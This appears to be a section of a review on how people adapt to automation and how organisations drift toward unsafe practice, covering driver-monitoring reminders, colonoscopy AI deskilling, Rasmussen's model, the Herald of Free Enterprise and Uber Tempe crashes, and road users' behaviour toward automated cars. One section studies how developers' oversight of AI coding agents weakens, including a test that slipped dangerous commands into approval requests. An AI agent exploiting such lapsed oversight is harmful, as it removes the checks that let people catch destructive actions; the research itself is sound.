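The drivers had learned to apply a small force within a few seconds of the blue light, as the monitor required, but not to supervise the car better. As the month went on, they more often looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the ten seconds before and after a reminder. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder ended.

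Drivers could learn little from the reminders except how to clear them, because the same message appeared whether or not they were attentive. About half of the reminders appeared when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

It is less clear whether the drivers were in more danger at the end of the month. A long lapse of attention is worse than a short one, and the reminders broke up the lapses. But IIHS argues that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The drivers' fast responses show that they could still notice a light on the display, which is much easier than noticing that the car is about to make a mistake.

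Cameras that watch the driver's face come closer to measuring attention than systems that track steering wheel movements. Carey reports in *Trust but Verify*, a press release from the American motoring organisation AAA, that the camera systems performed better in AAA's tests. A weight on the wheel would not fool a camera. But drivers can also adapt to a camera by keeping their eyes on the road while thinking about something else, and Nordhoff's interviewees reported that their minds wandered.

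### Drivers who stayed careful

Other researchers have found less reason for concern. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent partially automated cars from four manufacturers to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. The drivers could switch the automation on and off as they liked, except on one randomly chosen day a week, when the researchers told them not to use it.

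On the days when they had a choice, drivers texted more and showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than with it off. The automation may not have caused this difference, because drivers tended to switch it off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when they would probably have put the phone down anyway. When the researchers compared automated driving with driving on days when they had forbidden the automation, the differences in fatigue and texting were no longer significant. Only listening to the radio was clearly more common with the automation on.

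If anything, this comparison should make the automation look worse, because the drivers used it mainly in easier conditions but drove manually in both easy and difficult conditions on the control days. The lack of a clear effect therefore seriously challenges the view that partial automation always distracts people.

Cooper and colleagues also found that drivers handled their phones more with each week of the study, whether or not they were using the automation. Some of the decline in attention may therefore have come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which alone could explain its upward trend. A field study that observes people only while they use automation, and not while they drive manually, could mistake such a change for an effect of the automation.

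According to Carey's account of the AAA Foundation's research with 30 drivers, they at first paid more attention to driving with the automation than without it, but began to relax and do other things after a few weeks. Those who received attention warnings received more of them as the weeks passed. A trial lasting one afternoon would probably have found only the initial caution.

Several differences between the studies may explain the rest of the disagreement:

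- Cooper's drivers had thorough training, including an hour of practice on the road with feedback. They also knew that researchers would assess them again at the end.
- Cooper's overall measure of distraction included listening to the radio and talking on the phone, while Reagan and colleagues counted only tasks that take the driver's eyes and hands. When Cooper's team examined those tasks separately, the differences between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance.
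- All the samples were small. In Cooper's study, recordings from the eighth week covered only 12 drivers.

The evidence that drivers learn to tolerate or manage attention warnings is therefore stronger than the evidence that automation makes them more distracted. Neither set of studies lasted long enough to show what happens after a year, when most drivers will still have seen few serious failures.

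### Shorter gaps after the automation is switched off

Automation may also influence how people drive without it. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, as part of the European L3Pilot project on automated driving (*Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, 2020). They analysed data from 28 of the 32 people they recruited. Each person first followed another car manually. The automation then followed a car for a few minutes at a gap of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, before the person took over again. Everyone experienced both gaps.

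People kept an average gap of 3.78 seconds before using the automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards, a reduction from about 68 metres to 48 at the 40 mph limit. Whether they had been free to watch the road or busy with a touchscreen game made no difference. Most people were unaware of copying the automation. After it had kept a 0.5-second gap, which 84% did not consider safe, 92% said that they had not kept the same distance themselves. Their own gaps were in fact much longer, but still shorter than before they used the automation.

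The full reduction probably overstates the carry-over from automation. The baseline manual drive always came first, so people may also have followed more closely because they had grown used to the simulator or wanted to finish. Comparing the two automated gaps is more reliable because the researchers varied their order. People shortened their own gap by 1.25 seconds after the automation had followed closely and by 0.9 seconds after it had kept more distance. That 0.35-second difference, or about 6 metres, is hard to explain except as an effect of the gap the automation kept.

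An average gap of 2.7 seconds is still longer than the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds that Louw and colleagues give as typical of drivers. But the experiment shows that the distance an automated car keeps can alter a driver's idea of a normal gap, even if the driver disapproves of that distance. Louw and colleagues therefore recommend that designers choose longer gaps. The experiment does not show how long the change lasts.

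The drivers held their shorter gaps about as steadily as their original ones, so they had changed their standard for an acceptable gap without becoming less skilful at controlling the car. Skill loss would appear as worse performance by people who were still trying to meet the old standard.

### Skill in colonoscopy and on the flight deck

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, and a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that they raise the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

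*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly use such a system perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for about 28 years on average.

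The doctors' experience makes the result surprising, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. The researchers did not randomise the change from one period to the other and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a general trend could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

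The effect on patients' health is also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They may mainly have missed smaller growths, but advanced adenomas were so rare that a modest change could have gone undetected.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

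| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients. However, some of the less experienced doctors contributed fewer than 30 examinations to the last phase, and they would have gained skill over two years of practice anyway, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

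The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once AI is removed. If so, it looks more like a loss of attention than of skill. Doctors used to the system pointing out growths may search the screen less actively, but may search properly again when they know it is unavailable. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the system, since it did not improve their results.

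If the Polish effect is real, it is a case of risk migration from patients examined with AI to patients examined without it. Suppose a clinic saw both the 8.1-point gain with AI and the 6-point loss without it. The clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in at least 43% of examinations, but patients examined without AI would be worse off than before. If the AI system broke down, care would then fall below its level before AI was introduced.

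Starting with AI could have a different effect from adopting it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally. Those trained with AI had better quality measures in the examinations they later performed. The study included only six endoscopists, so individual talent could account for the difference.

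Pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their feel for handling the aircraft. Lee and Seppelt report that some pilots switch it off and fly manually to keep in practice, as the plant operators in Bainbridge's account did when they ran the process by hand at night. This shows that these pilots take the danger seriously, but not how much skill they would lose without the practice.

Automation also changes which skills people need, and training does not always keep up. Lee and Seppelt cite a finding that 75% of the questions in a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that the equipment had automated. The equipment let operators track more ships, so they needed to better understand the rules for avoiding collisions, which the exam tested much less.

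### Approval habits with AI coding agents

Software developers now supervise automation in a similar way. An AI coding agent writes code and also acts on the developer's computer, for example by running commands or reading files. By default, many agents ask permission before such actions, so the developer must repeatedly decide whether to approve a request that is nearly always harmless.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users of its agent Claude Code change with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, automatic approval of all actions rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

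Two other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. A higher rate of interruption also does not by itself mean that experienced users are watching more closely, because they may be doing harder work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they interrupt more during complex tasks.

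The approvals they gave up may not have protected them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% alone proves little, because most requests are safe. In a more informative experiment, a research company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

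Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and it happened over hours rather than weeks.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear of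 problems and to approve quickly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Review of the finished code may weaken with experience as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

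Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, arguing that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers comment when they object to something, and even a reviewer who reads closely will find little to object to in good code. The agents received updates during the study and may have improved, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly. The results could reflect complacency, well-calibrated trust, or both.

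Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight therefore depends on the type of mistake. Interruption is a reasonable substitute for advance approval when an agent misunderstands the task or changes more than the developer wanted, because a developer who is watching can stop it and undo the work. These are also the mistakes that developers watch for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

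It is a poor substitute when the harm is immediate, because an agent can delete a database or send a password to a stranger before anyone can react. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not add safeguards to compensate, and they tended to check the requests they still received less closely. The change in habits probably reduces human oversight of actions that nobody can undo, although the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that this oversight was already weak.

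## How organisations move toward the limits of safe operation

A developer who approves an agent's request without reading it saves a few seconds and usually loses nothing. Organisations make similar savings on a larger scale when they drop an inspection or a second staff member that has not seemed necessary for a while. Rasmussen's 1997 model explains why such savings tend to move everyday practice toward the limits of safe operation, even when no individual has become complacent.

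### Three boundaries and two pressures

A job rarely dictates exactly how people must do it. They choose among methods that differ in cost, effort, risk and interest. Rasmussen pictures all the available ways of working as a space with three boundaries:

- Past the boundary of economic failure, the organisation cannot pay its way.
- Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up.
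- Past the boundary of acceptable performance, people may lose control of the process. If they cannot undo the step that took them there, an accident may follow.

Practice shifts constantly within this space because conditions vary from day to day and people try things out. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations have no overall direction by themselves, but managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working, so people tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. This moves practice away from economic failure and excessive workload and toward the remaining boundary, that of safe operation.

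Suppose a crew must inspect a pump every seven days. In a busy month they leave it for ten, and the pump is fine. Ten days becomes the habit, so in the next busy month they extend the interval to fourteen. Nobody decided to inspect the pump half as often, and each new interval seemed only a little longer than the one before.

The drift is hard to stop partly because the boundaries differ in how much warning they give. A firm can see losses in its accounts, and overworked staff complain, but people who approach the safety boundary may notice nothing. Rasmussen's diagram therefore shows the real boundary separately from the one people perceive, with a margin for error between them.

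Rasmussen offered the model as an alternative to searching for human error. Accident investigators often name such error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Because people rarely follow instructions exactly, an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. But if practice has already moved close to the boundary, preventing that mistake only delays the accident until a different one triggers it.

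Rasmussen's original model has no equations or units, so a manager cannot use it to work out how fast practice is moving or how much room is left. In a variety of scenarios, a 2021 system dynamics model, which simulates how pressures and responses feed back on one another over time, reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described. Pressure to perform shifted the level of risk the simulated organisation accepted, until it was operating close to catastrophic failure. Lyneis and Madnick (2008) had already built a simulation of workplace safety in which organisations can also learn from their mistakes. Simulations like these can help people compare remedies, and they show that Rasmussen's idea is coherent. They are not evidence that real organisations drift, because the modellers built the pressures into the simulations.

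### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which the government set up after the disaster.

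The chief officer of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did not report to the captain before departure, and the captain did not ask for a report. According to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, the captain was using the same system as every previous captain of the ferry, and the company's senior captain had approved it. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors.

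Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in six areas of work. People made these decisions at different times, mostly without seeing what the others had decided.

| Area of work | Contribution in Rasmussen's diagram | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ship design | Stability analysis, and equipment the shipyard added | Stability |
| Cargo | Truck companies' habit of overloading | Stability |
| Passengers | Excess numbers on board | Stability |
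| Harbour design | Separate berth designs at Calais and Zeebrugge | Docking procedure |
| Traffic scheduling | The ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, and time pressure | Docking procedure and crew habits |
| Ship operation | Standing orders and the captain's planning | Crew habits |

Most of these choices made sense locally. A scheduler who moves a ferry to another route is doing ordinary work, and a captain under time pressure has reason to keep a routine that has always worked. The safety of either choice depended on what the other departments had done. Rasmussen argues that an analyst can easily see the dangerous combinations afterwards, but that people busy with their own part of the operation very likely could not see them at the time.

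Barry Sheen, the judge who led the official inquiry, was less forgiving. The *Los Angeles Times* article "North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'" quotes his finding that the "disease of sloppiness" affected the company's management from top to bottom. He also held the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun partly responsible. More careful people would have prevented the accident if sloppiness was the main cause, but if Rasmussen is right, they would have faced the same pressures and probably developed similar habits.

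The company's record partly supports each side. Its ferries had left port with the bow or stern doors open at least five times before, so the problem went beyond one crew. But according to the UK P&I Club, management heard about some of these incidents and did not tell the captains of its other ferries. Those managers could see at least this danger across departments, so not knowing about one another's decisions does not excuse them.

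Zeebrugge is also better evidence that separate choices interacted than that the company moved gradually toward the limit of safe operation. The captain had inherited the departure routine from earlier captains, and it may have been just as dangerous years before. If so, the company had been near the limit for a long time without moving any closer.

### Why layered defences weaken unseen

Designers of hazardous plants use several layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. But a layer can stop working without anyone noticing, because the others still work. Rasmussen therefore expects the layers to degrade together over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. A worker's distance from the boundary of safe operation then depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers.

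Safety barriers can weaken considerably without an accident. Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and an accident happens only if all three fail on the same occasion. All three then fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of the occasions when the plant needs them. If each barrier's failure rate rises to 30%, all three fail on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 27 in 1,000, of those occasions.

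The plant has become 27 times more dangerous. But if it needs its barriers ten times a year, it still has a 76% chance of getting through the next year without an accident. In a year without an accident, the managers can see what they have saved on maintenance and training, and their safety record is as good as before.

Real barriers are rarely independent. Suppose the plant is short of staff on one occasion in ten, and each barrier then fails 55% of the time, compared with 5% otherwise. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time on average, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. But all three now fail together about 17 times in 1,000, compared with once if they were independent. If the barriers always failed together, they would do so 100 times in 1,000, as often as a single barrier fails.

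Migration makes this kind of dependence likely because the same budget and deadlines affect every barrier. A risk assessment that multiplies the barriers' separate failure rates will therefore tend to underestimate the risk in an organisation under pressure.

### Tolerated violations and missing control

People often know that they are breaking a rule and that their managers know it too. The French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti described this in health care. In his account, written rules define a safe way of working, but demand for output and staff convenience pull practice outside it. Practice then settles into violations that colleagues and supervisors accept because everyone gains from them. A few people go further and act in ways their colleagues would consider reckless.

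For instance, a nurse who skips the second signature on a routine prescription during a busy shift may be in the tolerated zone. The hospital treats more patients and the nurse goes home on time. Banning the shortcut again would achieve little, since it is already against the rules. The hospital would do better to find out which tolerated shortcuts have used up a safety margin, and either make the rule workable or enforce it. A count of violations does not show which shortcuts these are, because it also depends on how many rules a ward has.

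*Going Solid* uses Rasmussen's model to explain how a hospital can come close to the boundary of safe operation within hours. A hospital with spare beds can absorb a surge of patients. Once every bed is full, surgery in one department may depend on another discharging a patient. The hospital has become more efficient by removing the spare capacity that kept one department's problems from spreading to others. This happens much faster than the erosion of a rule over years, and the hospital can reverse it as soon as beds become free.

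Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, generalised Rasmussen's idea, arguing that systems migrate toward higher risk unless something controls the migration. Her accident model, STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes), treats safety as a control problem. Each level, from government through company management to operators, has to impose limits on the level below and check that they hold. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups STAMP with Rasmussen's framework because both explain accidents by how a whole social and technical system works. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen with emphasising that systems change, when most engineers thought of them as static.

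The words "unless controlled" make Leveson's claim hard to refute. If an organisation stays safe for decades, a defender of the claim can say that its controls must have worked. The claim is more useful as a design rule, because an engineer who follows it has to name the control meant to stop each kind of drift and check that somebody operates it.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

Companies that develop automation face the same pressures. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

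Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change the system discarded the record of where she had been. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Three safeguards that might have helped were already missing or restricted.

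| Safeguard | What Uber had done | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Disabled them while Uber's system was driving | The radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Suppressed it for one second, and ruled it out if it could only soften a crash | To avoid braking for false alarms and let the operator take over |
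| A second person in the car | Removed this person in September and October 2017 | To run more test vehicles, after a tablet had simplified note-taking |

The remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

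These safeguards were not independent, so one person's lapse of attention defeated most of the protection at once. Uber's software held back emergency braking on the assumption that the operator would take over, and the company had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was not watching. A camera recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a violation.

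Control was also weak at the levels above the operator. Uber's automated driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties, without experience in safety management. Arizona did not review safety plans before companies began testing, and the federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them. Rasmussen had warned that management changes more slowly than technology, and that law and regulation change more slowly still.

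The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, and it attributed both to a poor safety culture. It did not describe the crash as migration. Only the removal of the second operator is clearly a movement toward the limit, because it has a date and a motive of the kind Rasmussen describes. The restrictions on braking were part of the design, and nothing in the report shows that supervision had once been stricter.

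Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it could have afforded the missing safeguards beforehand. It resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. Engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked out which system should have priority in controlling the brakes, so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

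### Wider margins, safety campaigns and visible boundaries

Rasmussen compares three ways of keeping practice away from the boundary. The obvious one is to widen the margin, for example with better brakes or a stronger structure. Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up the extra room, and cited responses to anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. In his view, drivers stay near the edge of control because they can feel how the car responds there, not because they hold an abstract quantity such as risk constant, which was Wilde's theory. The simulator results from Delft fit this view loosely, since drivers regulated their rate of steering-wheel reversals more closely than their tension or effort.

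Once people have adapted, safety depends on how easily they can recover from a mistake. Suppose a tyre begins to slide at 80 km/h in a certain bend, but the driver can regain control at up to 90 km/h. An improved tyre grips until 100 km/h and then loses grip suddenly. A driver who likes to stay just below the point of sliding now goes 20 km/h faster and cannot recover if the tyre slides. Rasmussen warns that such an improvement can make a system more dangerous. The same concern applies to automation that works smoothly until it reaches the limits of its operational design domain and then hands over control abruptly.

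Safety campaigns counter the pressures to reduce cost and effort, but they don't move the boundary of safe operation. Because those pressures never stop, campaigns can hold practice in place only while the organisation keeps them up. Uber had a rule against using phones in its test vehicles, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking it. Half received further training and half lost their jobs. The company checked too seldom to put steady pressure on everyone else.

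Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise handling the system close to it. Making it visible may take little, as the *Herald* shows. *The MV Herald of Free Enterprise Capsized 30 Years Ago*, a post on a seafarers' forum, recounts that a sister ship left Dover with its doors open in 1983 after an assistant bosun slept through the call to stations. One of the company's captains later pointed out to management that the bridge had no indicator for the doors. An indicator would have shown the captain at each departure whether the doors were open, without relying on anyone's motivation.

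This approach has the advantage of working with people's tendency to adapt. Someone who knows where the limit is can work efficiently without crossing it, and Rasmussen thought this might be safer than demanding a very wide margin that then erodes unpredictably. The Delft steering guidance that faded out at high speed gives some support, since most drivers stayed below the speed at which they knew it would weaken.

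Making boundaries visible also has limits. People may treat a visible boundary as a target, which is acceptable only if the designers have put it in the right place and left room for recovery. The designers may not be able to place it at all. Rasmussen thought risk analysts could identify the boundaries of a well-structured chemical or nuclear plant, but that doing so for less structured work was still a research problem. An automated car on public roads is closer to the less structured case, because its safe limits change with the rain, the traffic and the behaviour of other people. Rasmussen argued for visible boundaries on theoretical grounds and did not report a trial comparing them with the alternatives.

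### Detecting drift before an accident

A serious objection to the theory is that people recognise drift only in hindsight. Rasmussen relied heavily on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the decisions that led to it and present them as a steady drift toward the accident. Other organisations may have made the same cuts without an accident, but no court examines them. We therefore cannot tell from disasters alone how often such cuts are dangerous.

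Some warning signs exist before an accident. The ferry company could have counted its departures with open doors, and Uber already had cameras in its cars. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, so a few minutes of randomly chosen video from that trip would probably have revealed the problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of her, so nobody can say whether her attention had declined over her 73 completed trips on the route or had been poor from the start.

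Showing drift before an accident requires measuring how practice is changing and estimating where the boundary of safe operation lies. Measuring the change is often easier. For example, without an accident to prompt the study, Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers' habits with AI-written code changed, but not how close those habits came to a dangerous mistake.

Where accidents are frequent and small, as on building sites, a company can judge its safety by counting injuries. For rare disasters, Rasmussen suggested using the risk analysis that justified the plant. The analysis includes an assumed failure rate for each barrier, which operators can compare with the actual rate in service.

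The imaginary plant with three barriers shows that this can work. If its staff test each barrier ten times a year, they should expect three failures in 30 tests at the original rate and nine after the decline. If they investigate whenever there are seven or more failures in a year, they would catch the decline within a year about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm in fewer than 3% of normal years. An accident would reveal the decline within a year only 24% of the time. The calculation assumes that the tests are honest and independent, and the tests would not detect that barriers had become more likely to fail together if their individual failure rates stayed the same.

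A list of bad decisions made before a disaster does not prove that the organisation migrated toward the limits of safe operation, but such drift may still be detectable. A fair test of Rasmussen's theory would record barrier failures at many similar sites from the start, then compare the sites that later had accidents with those that did not.

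## How automated vehicles and the drivers around them change each other

People outside an automated car adapt to it as well. If the car gives way to anyone who moves into its path, pedestrians and other drivers may learn to go first and to leave it less room. A car that stops for everyone makes slow progress, so its makers program it to drive more assertively, and the people around it adjust again. The theory behind the first step of this loop is clear, but the measurements conflict, and researchers know much less about the later steps.

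### Why a car that always yields invites others to go first

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a meeting at a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can step out safely. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yields to a human driver but not to a self-driving car.

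Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign payoffs to a similar encounter between a cyclist and a car at a zebra crossing. The table shows their payoffs when the driver is human, with the cyclist's listed first. It omits the cyclist's option of dismounting and walking, and the driver's payoff of 15 was calculated from the odds they report.

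| | Driver goes | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist yields | 8, 15 | 6, 1 |
| Cyclist goes | −500, −200 | 20, 7 |

The cyclist does best by going if the driver stops and by yielding if the driver goes. Suppose the driver goes with probability p. The cyclist's average payoff is 8p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 2p, for yielding and −500p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 520p, for going. The two are equal when p is 14/522, or about 2.7%. A cyclist who thinks the driver is more likely than that to go should yield.

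If an automated car always stops, p is zero. In Michieli and Badia's version for such a car, the cyclist earns 20 by going and only 3 by waiting, so the cyclist always goes. This result depends partly on their assumption that the car gets a higher payoff for stopping than for driving on, even when the cyclist waits. A passenger in a hurry would be unlikely to share that preference. But even without that assumption, the cyclist will go if they can move first and are sure that the car will then stop.

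The exact probabilities are less reliable. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the cyclist yields to a human driver 94% of the time and the driver stops 97% of the time, so both would wait for each other in about 91% of meetings. Real road users avoid most of these standoffs because they know the local customs. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that these customs reinforce themselves, because crossing is riskier in a city where drivers expect pedestrians to wait. Local customs would not matter with an automated car that yields everywhere.

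Millard-Ball imagines three outcomes. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Cities may put up fences and fine people who step into the road. Or people may go on driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians give way and so gets there faster.

Michieli and Badia tested the second outcome by adding a fine of 15 for crossing in front of the car, and found that the cyclist then yields. The fine alone would not have achieved this, because it lowers the cyclist's payoff for crossing to 5 (from 20), which is still more than the original 3 for waiting. The cyclist yields because Michieli and Badia also raised the payoff for waiting to 15, on the grounds that waiting is now the correct behaviour. They also assume that every offender pays. A city that fined only some offenders would need a much larger fine, or a public that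 had come to see stepping out as wrong.

### Whether drivers cut in closer

Drivers who change lanes in front of an automated car can also count on it to brake. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for signs of this reliance in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second recordings from sensors on Waymo's automated cars. They found 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of other human drivers within 75 metres of it.

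| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median of the smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

The typical gap drivers left when they cut in front of the Waymo car was two metres shorter. They also cut in at higher speeds, but the gap was still shorter when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 metres for the Waymo car against 9.25).

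The shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, but they should also have been more common if drivers simply took whatever they could from a car that always yields. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking prevents gaps under 5 metres from lasting. Another possible reason is that all the Waymo cars ran similar software, while the human drivers ranged from timid to aggressive. A car that always keeps a generous distance would seldom leave other drivers a very tight gap, whatever they intended.

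The last row of the table is a problem for the whole study. Alhuraish and colleagues define the smallest distance as the minimum over the full lane change, including the moment of entry. It cannot be larger than the entry gap in any single case, so its median cannot be larger than the median entry gap. But the reported median is larger in both groups, by about 4 metres or more, so at least one of the two measurements does not match its definition.

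The reported speeds are also inconsistent. The cars that cut in were a median of 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car. The paper calls this a higher closing speed, but a faster car in front is pulling away. The paper also gives the speed difference as zero or negative in 91.4% of cases, which is incompatible with a positive median. The two-metre difference may still hold after a correction, but it is not yet reliable enough to base a car's design on.

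The recordings are also old. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that the dataset mostly reflects how Waymo's cars drove before 2021. In 2023 they filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter, and the footage showed short headways and abrupt braking that the dataset underrepresents. Waymo's processing smooths the recorded paths, which may remove some of the sharpest manoeuvres.

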